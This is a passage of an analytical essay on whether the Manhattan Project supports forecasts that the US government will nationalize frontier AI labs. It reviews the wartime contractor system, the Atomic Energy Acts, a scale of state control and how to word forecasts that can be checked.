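# The Manhattan Project analogy in forecasts that governments will nationalize AGI

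## The Manhattan Project and the forecast built on it

The Manhattan Project was the United States government program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is now a standard reference in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as "frontier labs", develop the most capable AI models today. Some forecasters expect governments to take over that work, and many of them cite the Manhattan Project as the precedent.

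The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) will decide military conflicts. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He has in mind something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not think the project requires literal nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of private firms or assets. He presents all this as description rather than advocacy, but according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial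 General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he is both calling for a new Manhattan Project and expecting one. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

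The government's role in nuclear development between 1939 and 1964 was less of a seizure than the shorthand "Manhattan Project" suggests. How well the analogy supports a forecast about AGI depends on that history.

### From a letter to an Army program

In August 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter, drafted with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably supporting the same research. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official short history, Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, took the letter to the White House on October 11. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next day and set up a committee on uranium. The committee's first report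 led to the first federal funding, $6,000 in February 1940 for experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. University laboratories did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, mostly with money from private foundations.

Money stayed scarce partly because the science looked doubtful. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, and two National Academy of Sciences reviews in the spring and summer of 1941 offered no early prospect of a weapon. A British report raised expectations that July. The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying the problem for the British government, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, took the British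 findings to the president on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost, but not to proceed to production.

Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale effort to December 1941, as many accounts do. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, and on December 16 a meeting under Vice President Henry Wallace endorsed a new organization for the work, with Bush in charge of the engineering and scientific effort. But Gosling writes, "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," and spreads the commitment over several steps: Roosevelt's handwritten approval of Bush's report on January 19, 1942, the Army's entry that summer, and the president's authorization of full-scale plants on December 28, 1942. A forecasting question modeled on this case has to specify which event counts as the government taking over, because "the government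 takes over" could mean any of several events spread over more than a year.

The US government, at war and afraid that Germany was ahead, committed itself to building a bomb before experts agreed that one was close. Aschenbrenner's account roughly has the government waiting for that agreement. In the autumn of 1942, managers at the chemical company DuPont thought that mass production of plutonium, one of the two usable bomb materials, was possible by 1945 at the earliest, and unlikely even then. On December 1, the Army told them to begin design and construction. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

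The Army became involved because the project now needed factories. In August 1942 its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, the office that gave the project its name, and on September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had helped build the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. From then on, in Gosling's account, scientists played a supporting role in a construction enterprise. Groves pursued three methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work, and he largely skipped the pilot plants that a manufacturer would have insisted on. This haste caused problems at the first uranium separation plant in late 1943, where vacuum tanks leaked, magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut down the first production line for repairs.

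The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put the total at roughly $22 billion in 2008 dollars, over five fiscal years. In its peak year, the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product. Federal commitment grew more than eighty-thousandfold in under three years, from the first $6,000 to the $500 million that Roosevelt approved in December 1942.

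About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Turnover was heavy, so the contractors had hired more than 600,000 people by the end of 1946. The work centered on three sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium on nearly half a million acres. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge in 1945, 15,000 in Richland (the town that served Hanford), and 6,000 in Los Alamos.

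Secrecy had a political use as well as a military one. As long as the White House backed him, Groves could count on money and make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. Aschenbrenner remarks that even the vice president did not know about the project. This was true of Harry Truman, who became vice president in 1945, but his predecessor, Wallace, was briefed on the uranium work in July 1941 and sat on the small group that set policy for it.

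### Who owned the plants and who ran them

The government paid for and owned the production plants, but private companies designed, built and, for the most part, operated them under contract. In this arrangement, called contractor operation, the state owns the plant and sets the task, and a private firm does the work.

The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Y-12, shows how far the division of labor went. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built it. Groves persuaded the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, a subsidiary of the photographic company Eastman Kodak, to operate it. Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric supplied equipment, and Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley supplied the science. Gosling writes that Groves stunned these contractors at a January 1943 meeting by demanding the first 96 separation tanks by July 1 and 500 by the end of the year, while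 the design of the tanks was still changing. Although Groves set the deadlines, the firms made many of the engineering choices. Tennessee Eastman, for instance, chose the layout of the plant's second stage, partly to simplify maintenance.

DuPont was harder to recruit. Critics had accused the company of profiteering from explosives in the First World War, and its managers doubted that the plutonium process would work at all. Groves appealed to their patriotism, but according to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from Roosevelt. The company took a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave all patents to the government, and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. It also demanded and got full charge of the plutonium project at Oak Ridge. DuPont built the experimental reactor there and then the full-scale works at Hanford, while the Chicago physicists who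 had invented the process complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary.

Union Carbide filled the same role at K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which another contractor, the Kellex Corporation, had designed.

DuPont, Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide kept their shareholders, managers and ordinary businesses throughout the project. The government wanted their organizational ability to turn a laboratory process into a working factory in two years, and it could get that by contract without owning the firms.

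### The legal monopoly and its loosening

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a peacetime successor to the Manhattan Engineer District, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission took over on January 1, 1947. Section 4 made it the exclusive owner of all plants for producing fissionable material, meaning plutonium or enriched uranium, apart from research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 5 gave it title to the material. Section 6 made it a crime for anyone to make or acquire an atomic weapon without its authorization. The result was an unusually complete state monopoly, meaning an activity that the law reserves for the government.

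Contractors stayed on under Section 4, which let the Commission hire firms to produce material in its plants if they submitted to frequent inspection, obeyed its security rules and did not subcontract without permission. Section 7 allowed the Commission to license civilian uses once it had reported on the use and given Congress ninety days in session to respond. But it could not license a use that produced fissionable material, outside narrow exceptions for research and for the Commission's own plants. A uranium-fueled power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so electric utilities could not own one.

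Congress extended the monopoly to knowledge through the Act's category of "restricted data", which covered all information on making weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the Commission had cleared it for publication. Privately funded research was not exempt. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful solely for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and provided compensation for their holders.

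The reactor ban lasted eight years, until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Commission license private companies to own and run reactors for terms of up to forty years. Congress declared in the Act that it wanted "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy. The United States kept title to the fuel, which utilities could hold under license and pay to use.

Section 108 also let the Commission suspend licenses, recapture nuclear material and order the operation of privately owned plants if Congress declared a war or a national emergency, with compensation for any damage. This clause is a closer legal model for an emergency takeover of private high-technology plants than anything Groves did, although it was a standby power over an industry that had been federally licensed from the start.

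Congress also allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. According to the statutory notes reproduced on CustomsMobile, Public Law 88-489 removed the clause that had kept title to licensed nuclear material with the government. But section 20 of the same law, according to a second note on the site, preserved all existing federal power to regulate the material and the plants.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | After the 1964 law |
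|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | State only | State only | State only |
| Plants that produce fissionable material | State, except small research facilities | State, except research and licensed facilities | As in 1954 |
| Fissionable material | State property | State property, private use under license | Private ownership possible, under license |
| Power reactors | No private ownership | Private ownership under license | As in 1954 |
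| Uranium ore after mining | Private ownership, licensed transfers | Private ownership, licensed transfers | As in 1954 |

Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but, as *Situational Awareness* notes, the law has never let them possess a finished one. Under the current provision, *42 USC 2061* on OpenJurist, the government is also still the exclusive owner of production facilities unless an exception applies.

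### Creating an industry and taking one over

In 1939 no company sold enriched uranium, plutonium or reactors. Nobody had made more than laboratory traces of enriched uranium, and the other two did not yet exist. The government financed and owned the plants from the start, and after the war it passed a law to keep everyone else out. Because it had created the industry rather than taken over an established commercial one, it had no shareholders to buy out and no paying customers to cut off.

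The government did take some private property. About 3,000 people around Oak Ridge had to leave their homes within weeks when the Army acquired the land. In 1946, patent holders and any owners of fissionable material lost rights, with compensation. But the main transfer of property under the 1946 Act was between government agencies, with the Manhattan Engineer District's plants, weapons and contracts passing to the Commission. Uranium ore supply was the only part of the business that existed commercially before the war, and Congress took less control of it. Congress reserved undiscovered deposits on public land for the government and gave the Commission power to requisition ore, but it let miners stay in business, required licenses for their sales and authorized the Commission to offer them guaranteed prices.

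So the project is weak evidence that a government will nationalize an existing industry, even one it considers vital to national security. It is much better evidence that a government will fund a technology no private investor would if it wants a weapon badly enough, and that it will hire established firms to build it. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin fits that record better than the word "nationalization" does.

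He could reply to the rest that superintelligence does not exist yet either, so a government could build it as something new, reserve it for itself, and leave commercial AI alone. He makes a similar argument himself, pointing out that nuclear weapons remained with the government while civilian nuclear power flourished in private hands. The law did come to allow this split, though private companies had to wait eight years after 1946 to own reactors and eighteen to own the fuel. But Congress could define the forbidden facility physically, as one able to produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time, and an inspector could check. The frontier labs hope to reach AGI from models they already sell for ordinary work, and it is not obvious where the corresponding line would be. If there is no such line, a government that wanted to reserve superintelligence would have to take over an existing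 business, which the United States did not have to do in 1942 or in 1946.

The bomb is also only one of the strategic technologies that governments have dealt with since the 1940s. Computing, the internet, biotechnology and spaceflight all had military uses and drew heavy public money, but forecasts that governments will nationalize AGI mention them far less often. Forecasters may be relying on the Manhattan Project to support a prediction that those other cases would weaken.

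## Decide what would count as nationalization

Forecasters mean very different things by a government takeover, so how far those other cases weaken the prediction depends on which outcome is being predicted. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a report from the think tank IAPS, describes a three-hour exercise in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Assuming that someone would develop it in the United States by 2035, they gave on average a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the system, and a 4 percent chance that the government would nationalize a company midway through building it. The same people gave both numbers in the same session, so the gap comes entirely from the outcome they were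 asked about. Readers can't judge whether a forecast is bold or cautious, or later check whether it was right, unless the forecaster specifies the outcome.

### A scale of state control

The levels below run roughly from weakest to strongest control. Someone outside government could apply each test using public documents, unless the government kept the arrangement secret.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
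| Regulation | A published rule binds every firm of a given kind, and each firm still chooses its own projects and customers within the rule |
| Purchasing | The government has a contract that the firm could have turned down |
| Compulsory orders | A legal order makes a particular firm take on work it had not agreed to, with a penalty for refusing |
| Minority shareholding | The government holds shares with half of the votes or fewer, and has no veto |
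| State direction | Officials can overrule the board on what the firm trains, releases or sells, while private investors still own most of it |
| State ownership | The government holds more than half of the voting shares, or holds title to the laboratory or the model itself |
| State monopoly | A law forbids the activity to everyone except the government and contractors working for it |

The line between contracting and compulsion needs care. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private firms' production for national defense, the government can force a company to put an existing government contract ahead of its other work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney still count that as contracting if the company signed willingly, and as compulsion only if the government forced it to accept the contract. Their rule is sensible to copy because it depends on one fact that a journalist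 could check.

The order of the levels is also approximate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea of leading AI companies giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A passive stake of that size would give officials less say over a company than one compulsory order, but it comes later on the scale because it starts to change who owns the company. A "golden share" can be a tiny holding with a veto over major decisions, so it belongs under state direction.

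Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 50 percent stakes is a borderline case. Dolan's *Automatic for the people* discusses it as part of a revival of nationalization, together with the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Half of the shares is not a majority, so control would depend on the voting rules and on who appoints the board. If enacted, the proposal would count as nationalization under a forecast that requires "at least half" of the shares, but not under one that requires "majority ownership".

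Nationalization also differs from state ownership, because it requires a transfer from a private owner. A laboratory that the government builds for itself, like the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, is state-owned but not nationalized. Altman remarked that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, and Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* blurs the distinction by treating this as a comment on nationalization. The government could run such a project without taking anything from OpenAI.

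Anderson-Samways and Delaney give a 4 percent chance to a government laboratory that does the whole job and a separate 4 percent to nationalization. But their nationalization category covers only a project that starts in one private lab and finishes in one government lab. If the government nationalized one company and made it work with two others, they would count the result as a consortium, which they give 14 percent. Their 4 percent for nationalization is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the government nationalizes at least one AI company.

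### Where the main predictions fall

Aschenbrenner's forecast covers several levels of government involvement. His comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin suggests purchasing, since both companies have private shareholders and sell to the Pentagon under contract. But he also argues in *Situational Awareness* that no chief executive should have unilateral command of superintelligence, and he expects the government to be "at the helm". That is state direction, which the Pentagon does not have over Boeing's airliner business. He expects the government to keep military uses for itself, which would be a partial state monopoly. He says literal nationalization "might" happen too. In a footnote, he calls his main version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a project to build weapons of mass destruction.

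Someone judging his forecast should ignore the word "project", because almost anything beyond ordinary regulation could fit it. They should use his details instead (the merger of the labs, the money from Congress, the secure site and the 2028 date), which are easier to check.

Other forecasters are more specific about the level of government control. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), as Anderson-Samways and Delaney summarize it, the government has a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls key training and deployment decisions. The state directs the developer there, but the developer remains privately owned.

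The research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that a consolidated Manhattan-style project was unlikely, and proposed "soft nationalization" as a better model, in which the state gains control over private labs through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership. The group sorted the available measures into thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe, that cover management, operations, security and finance. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside a lab, and limits on computing range from reporting to state ownership of the large clusters. The group expects the government to combine levers as its security worries grow and to take full ownership only as a last resort, partly because of the legal and economic obstacles.

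Three invented scenarios show how the combinations might work. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia start hiring away top researchers, and Washington restricts the researchers' travel and puts liaisons in the labs. In the second, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons leads to security clearances, government seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. The government fully acquires a company only in the third, set in 2035, when it buys out a single biotechnology startup whose AI system makes it easy to design bioweapons.

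"Soft nationalization" is a useful description of how government control could grow, and probably more realistic than a single takeover. It is weaker as a forecast because governments apply its mildest measures to most large industries. The forecast can't be shown wrong unless it specifies how much control would count as nationalization.

The question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, defines soft nationalization. A company counts as softly nationalized if the government meets at least one condition in two of three categories: management, operations and finance. Permanent liaisons with broad oversight authority would satisfy the management category, and mandatory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry standard would satisfy operations. A company could therefore qualify even if private investors kept every share and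 all the profits. By that standard, the American nuclear power industry has arguably been softly nationalized for decades, because it has federal licenses and resident federal inspectors, although private companies own much of it.

### Weak evidence for a strong claim

When "nationalization" covers everything from subsidies to seizing the labs, readers can mistake evidence of subsidies for evidence of seizure. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists measures including equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing and export controls, and concludes that "by that definition, the nationalization of AI has already begun". He states his definition openly and says that governments in most democracies are unlikely to seize the labs, but a reader who remembers only the conclusion may be misled. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI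 Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, is more careful. It warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies" and asks who has custody of a model and who decides on its release. It finds that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that formal nationalization is not close.

A forecaster who does not distinguish between the government buying a lab and signing contracts with it can never be proved wrong. If the government buys a lab, the forecast was right. If it only signs contracts, the forecaster can say that nationalization has begun, and if it does nothing this year, that the process is at an early stage.

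Some arithmetic shows how little the weak evidence is worth. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4 percent chance that the government will end up owning a frontier lab. Suppose also that the Pentagon would sign large AI contracts in 95 percent of the futures that lead to ownership and in 90 percent of those that do not. (These figures are invented.) When the contracts arrive, the chance of ownership becomes

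0.04 × 0.95 / (0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.90) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 percent. The contracts barely matter, because the Pentagon would probably have signed them anyway. Now suppose that a congressional committee approves a bill to buy a majority of a lab's shares, and that this would happen in 50 percent of the futures that lead to ownership but only 2 percent of the others. The same calculation takes the forecaster from 4 percent to 51 percent. What matters is how much more often an event happens on the way to ownership than otherwise, and most of what people cite as creeping nationalization does poorly on that measure.

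Forecasters' answers can differ by tens of percentage points depending on the level of control and the companies a question covers. In September 2025, traders on the Manifold question put the chance of soft nationalization by 2030 at 78 percent for at least one frontier company, and the chance of hard nationalization, meaning majority ownership or comprehensive government control, at 47 percent. For OpenAI alone, the figures were 49 and 21 percent. On Metaculus, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) had corresponding figures of 75 and 40 percent for any frontier company, and 25 and 12 percent for OpenAI. The Manifold market had few traders and the Metaculus question only two forecasters, so the probabilities themselves don't deserve much trust.

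Vague wording hides those differences. Another Manifold question, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, resolves yes if the federal government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory. Traders put the probability at 23 percent in September 2025, but the question doesn't define control, so one trader could have been estimating the chance of a share purchase and another the chance of an order to delay a model.

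### One joint venture, two verdicts

Imagine that in October 2027 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind form a joint venture with a large cloud provider, under a contract with the Pentagon. The companies own all of the venture's shares and appoint its managers. The contract lets the Pentagon start and stop training runs and gives it a copy of the finished model to use as it likes. The venture's researchers need security clearances. The companies keep selling their ordinary products outside the venture, and nothing else changes before the end of 2030.

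Two forecasters both predicted in 2026 that "the US government will take over AGI development by the end of 2030". By the deadline, the government has bought a service and a copy of a model, but it owns no part of any lab and has taken nothing away from one. The first forecaster had in mind Aschenbrenner's account, which suggests that a joint venture of labs, cloud providers and the government might come about "via defense contracting or similar", and can claim to have been right. The second forecaster meant state ownership, so that forecast is wrong.

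Under other definitions, the answer depends on the details of the arrangement. Anderson-Samways and Delaney require that the government both decide when to start and stop training and acquire the final model. If the venture built the first system to reach their tenfold threshold, it would count as a government-led consortium. If the government had no power over training runs, the venture would not count as government-led at all, even if the Pentagon still got its copy. They also say the White House would not be leading a project if it could halt a company's training run but never acquired the model.

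Under the Manifold question about several companies, the venture is clearly not hard nationalization. The clearances would probably satisfy the operations category for soft nationalization, but the venture would need to satisfy a second category as well, and it doesn't. If the Pentagon also stationed a permanent liaison with broad oversight authority inside the venture, the answer could change to yes.

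Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* would be harder to settle. Its test is whether the government can override the board and executives on core business decisions, development or deployment, but it excludes ordinary contract enforcement. The Pentagon's power to stop a training run comes from a contract Anthropic signed, so traders could argue for either answer. On the scale above, a forecaster should record the venture both as purchasing, because of its legal form, and as state direction, because of the Pentagon's power over training.

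### Wording a forecast that can fail

A usable forecast specifies the country, because the Chinese government can steer Chinese labs closely without owning them, and a question about "governments" would leave it unclear whether that counts. It lists the companies and includes their successors, since a named company could disappear in a merger before the deadline. It also defines one level of control that counts as nationalization, specifies which weaker measures do not, and includes a date.

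Secrecy could also hide a nationalization. Anyone judging from public documents in 1944 would have concluded that the United States had no atomic bomb project. A forecast about a national security program therefore needs a rule for handling facts that come out late.

The statement below is for forecasting state ownership. To forecast state direction instead, a forecaster could replace ownership with the power to overrule the board, and add a sentence on whether powers that a company grants by contract count. Forecasting both is better still, as long as the forecaster reports the two probabilities separately.

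> By 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on December 31, 2030, the US federal government will own at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or a successor that has most of that company's researchers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The government owns a company if it holds more than half of the voting shares, directly or through a parent company, or if it has taken title to the company's most capable model and can legally bar the company from using it. Regulation, contracts, compulsory orders, smaller shareholdings and vetoes do not count. The judges will decide on March 31, 2031, from statutes, court records, securities filings and official announcements, and will answer "no" if these don't settle the question. They will change the answer to "yes" if documents released by the end of 2035 show that the government secretly met the test before the deadline.

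## Find what the analogy contributes to a forecast

A forecast with a clear outcome and a date can still rest on a poor comparison. To find out how much the forecast depends on the Manhattan Project, a reader can write out its premises as separate sentences, each of which could be true or false, and note what support the forecaster offers for each. The reader can then cross out the premises supported only by the Manhattan Project and see what conclusion the others support. A crossed-out premise may still be true, but anyone who believes it needs another reason.

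Some mentions of the bomb are only illustrations, and those can stay. Aschenbrenner, for example, asks his readers to imagine the country developing atomic bombs "by letting Uber just improvise". His point is that a start-up can't run a weapons program, and that argument would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever built a bomb. One can test other mentions by supposing that atomic bombs had proved physically impossible and asking whether the forecaster would still have grounds for the premise.

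### Aschenbrenner's argument without the bomb

The forecast in *Situational Awareness* breaks down into about nine premises.

| Premise | Support from the Manhattan Project | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives around 2027 and superintelligence soon after | None | Trends in computing power, algorithms and the ways labs turn models into useful agents |
| Superintelligence will decide wars | Illustration only | Arguments about hacking, drone swarms and engineered diseases |
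| Private labs can't protect their models from Chinese spies | None | Poor security at the labs, and the limits of what any company can do |
| No chief executive should command such a weapon | Illustration only | Civilian control of the armed forces |
| Safety decisions will come too fast for regulators or competing labs | None | Commercial pressure, slow rulemaking |
| Agreement among scientists, executives and officials will trigger action | Main support | Growing official attention to AI in 2023 |
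| The government will then act suddenly and on a huge scale | Strong support | The Covid response of 2020 |
| The labs will merge into one effort under one command | Main support | Voluntary commitments the labs made in 2023, and the benefits of pooling chips and staff |
| The core researchers will move to one secret site | Only support | The need for secure workplaces, though not for a single one |

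Without the Manhattan Project analogy, the forecast has no basis for predicting a single secret site, and it loses most of the support for the merger and the trigger. The prediction of a sudden response then depends on the comparison with Covid. The arguments about espionage, command and safety don't depend on the analogy, so it still matters how much government control they justify.

Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. He argues that no private company could hold out against a Chinese intelligence service whose first priority was stealing model weights. The labs would need American intelligence agencies to help vet and monitor their researchers, and the government to guard their data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab already. If that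 is right, Washington has a strong motive to act, regardless of the Manhattan Project precedent. But defense contractors already operate with clearances, monitoring and guards while remaining private, so the argument better supports strict security at each lab than a single merged project.

The wartime record even weakens his case here. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2022 study in which Toby Ord documented how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a site as closely guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

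Aschenbrenner argues that a company's chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, whereas courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state. This argument doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project analogy, and the comparison with nuclear weapons complicates it. The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, as *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out, and polls find most Americans uncomfortable with that policy. Gibbons is warning about heads of AI labs who decide alone to release powerful models, but a government project could simply move such decisions to the president. Anyone who fears concentrated power therefore has to ask for more than a transfer of control to the government.

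Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that some decisions will have to be made quickly. He imagines decision-makers who can't tell whether the next generation of superintelligence will stay under control, then learn that China has stolen the model weights, and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such choices, and that competing labs would have to coordinate before any of them could pause without falling behind. This supports giving some official the power to stop every lab at once, but Congress could do that by statute and leave the labs separate and private. He also admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle these decisions competently.

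The remaining arguments support tight security at the labs and a government power to halt them. On the scale of state control, that means regulation, or state direction at most. The arguments also don't establish when the government would act. Aschenbrenner's trend lines help estimate when the technology will arrive, but not how fast Congress will respond.

A need for government action is also weak evidence that the government will act. Aschenbrenner presents his forecast as description, but his arguments about spies, command and safety mostly take the form "we will need the government". By his own account, the labs badly need better security, yet most of them have failed to take it seriously. Apart from history, his reasons for thinking that Washington will do better are that he is sure officials will see the matter as he does and that most of his San Francisco friends find the idea obvious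 once they consider it. Both reasons are weak, so his prediction that the government will act depends mainly on the precedents of 1941 and 2020.

Some invented numbers show where the analogy matters most. Take the forecast that one government-led project will include the leading American labs by the end of 2028. A forecaster who accepts the whole essay might give a 60 percent chance that AI alarms Washington in time, 50 percent that officials then decide private control is intolerable, 70 percent that they act before the deadline, and 60 percent that they do it by creating a single project. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the forecast is

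0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

Now the forecaster removes the Manhattan Project. With only ordinary politics as a guide, the chance of acting in time falls to 40 percent and the chance of a single project to 15 percent:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02.

The analogy accounted for about 11 of the 13 percentage points. The forecast would have fallen to 7 percent if only the speed of the response had changed, and to 3 percent if only its form had changed. The Manhattan Project matters most to this forecaster as a reason to expect one big project instead of a collection of rules and contracts.

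So far, the essay's predictions have done better where Aschenbrenner extended trend lines than where he relied on history. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's claims in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track. Most of the political ones had not come true, or events had gone the other way. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

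### What the Covid comparison adds

Aschenbrenner's other main analogy is the American response to Covid in early 2020. He recalls that the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows while the epidemic was growing exponentially. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects AI to follow the same course, with a long period of neglect followed by a crude and enormous response.

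Covid is better evidence than the Manhattan Project that Washington can move quickly. It is recent, and the response took weeks, while more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval of Bush's report. But the Covid response took a different form from the Manhattan Project. Governors and mayors issued most of the closure orders, Congress sent money to households and businesses, and the federal government bought vaccines under contract from private companies. It did not merge Pfizer with Moderna or move their scientists to a secret site. A forecaster who had only Covid to go on would expect a sudden increase in federal money and contracts, and would expect the labs to keep their current owners.

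Both analogies also have a selection problem, because Aschenbrenner chose episodes in which the government did eventually act. To learn how often expert alarm leads to a crash program, he would have to include the cases where it didn't. Climate scientists, for example, reached broad agreement decades ago, and no crash program followed. He could fairly reply that AI, like Covid, moves too fast for governments to delay that long. But among fast emergencies, the 2008 financial crisis is a closer precedent for state ownership than either of his. Within ten days that September, the federal government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and agreed to take nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG. Those companies were failing, however, and Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the labs to be failing when superintelligence is near.

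### The internet, the bomber and the bomb

Critics can accuse a forecaster of selective reliance, which means basing a forecast on one past case and omitting, without giving a reason, others that suggest a different outcome. Aschenbrenner does discuss other technologies, so a critic would be wrong to say he forgot them. He describes how Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which he says cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He also mentions radar, satellites, rockets and gene technology, and directly compares AGI with the internet.

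However, he doesn't consider what most of these cases imply about who will control development in the first place, so they don't lower his forecast. He lists them when discussing the civilian uses of superintelligence, where he argues that private companies will have their turn once the dangerous period is over. He also offers Boeing as a model for the project's contracts. The cases don't all fit the list neatly. Gene technology, for example, came out of university laboratories, not a weapons program.

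The internet gets even less attention. In the introduction to the series, Aschenbrenner complains that mainstream commentators expect at most "another internet-scale technological change", and compares the people who see further to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. In the chapter on the project, he writes that AGI will fall into a category "more like nukes than the internet". Both times he uses the internet as an example of a change that is too small. He doesn't say in either passage how the government treated it, which is the information a forecast of nationalization needs.

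He concedes that AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, but replies that nuclear technology was too. This counters the view that a civilian market rules out state control, but it gives no reason to group AI with the bomb rather than with satellites, which were also dual-use.

He argues that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. If so, AGI resembles the bomb in the respect that generals care about most. He then assumes that military importance settles who will run the development. We can check this assumption about how governments behave by looking at other technologies that militaries thought vital. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* that most military technologies don't resemble the bomb.

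Aschenbrenner talks explicitly about reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes the frequency of an outcome. He places his project in the class of weapons of mass destruction. Since governments control nearly everything in that class, accepting his classification almost settles the forecast. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes nuclear weapons as unique in human history, because owning even one old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. If that is true, the relevant class may have only one member, which is too few to give a frequency.

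So Aschenbrenner does cover the cases, but he argues for only part of his classification and assumes the part his forecast depends on.

Other forecasters may be more open to the charge. Readers can test them by asking what criterion groups AI with the bomb and then applying it to rockets and computers. A forecaster who needs a new reason for each exclusion is probably choosing cases by their outcome. Readers can also check whether the forecaster leaves out inconvenient parts of the favorite case, such as DuPont's private ownership or the expert doubts of 1941, and whether rival cases ever lower the probability. A longer list of precedents doesn't solve this problem by itself. Fortune's AI editor, whom SoylentNews quotes, put the Manhattan Project beside the space race and early AI research as breakthroughs that the government funded and largely directed, but a list of state-led projects can't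 show how often states take the lead.

### Nationalization argued from other histories

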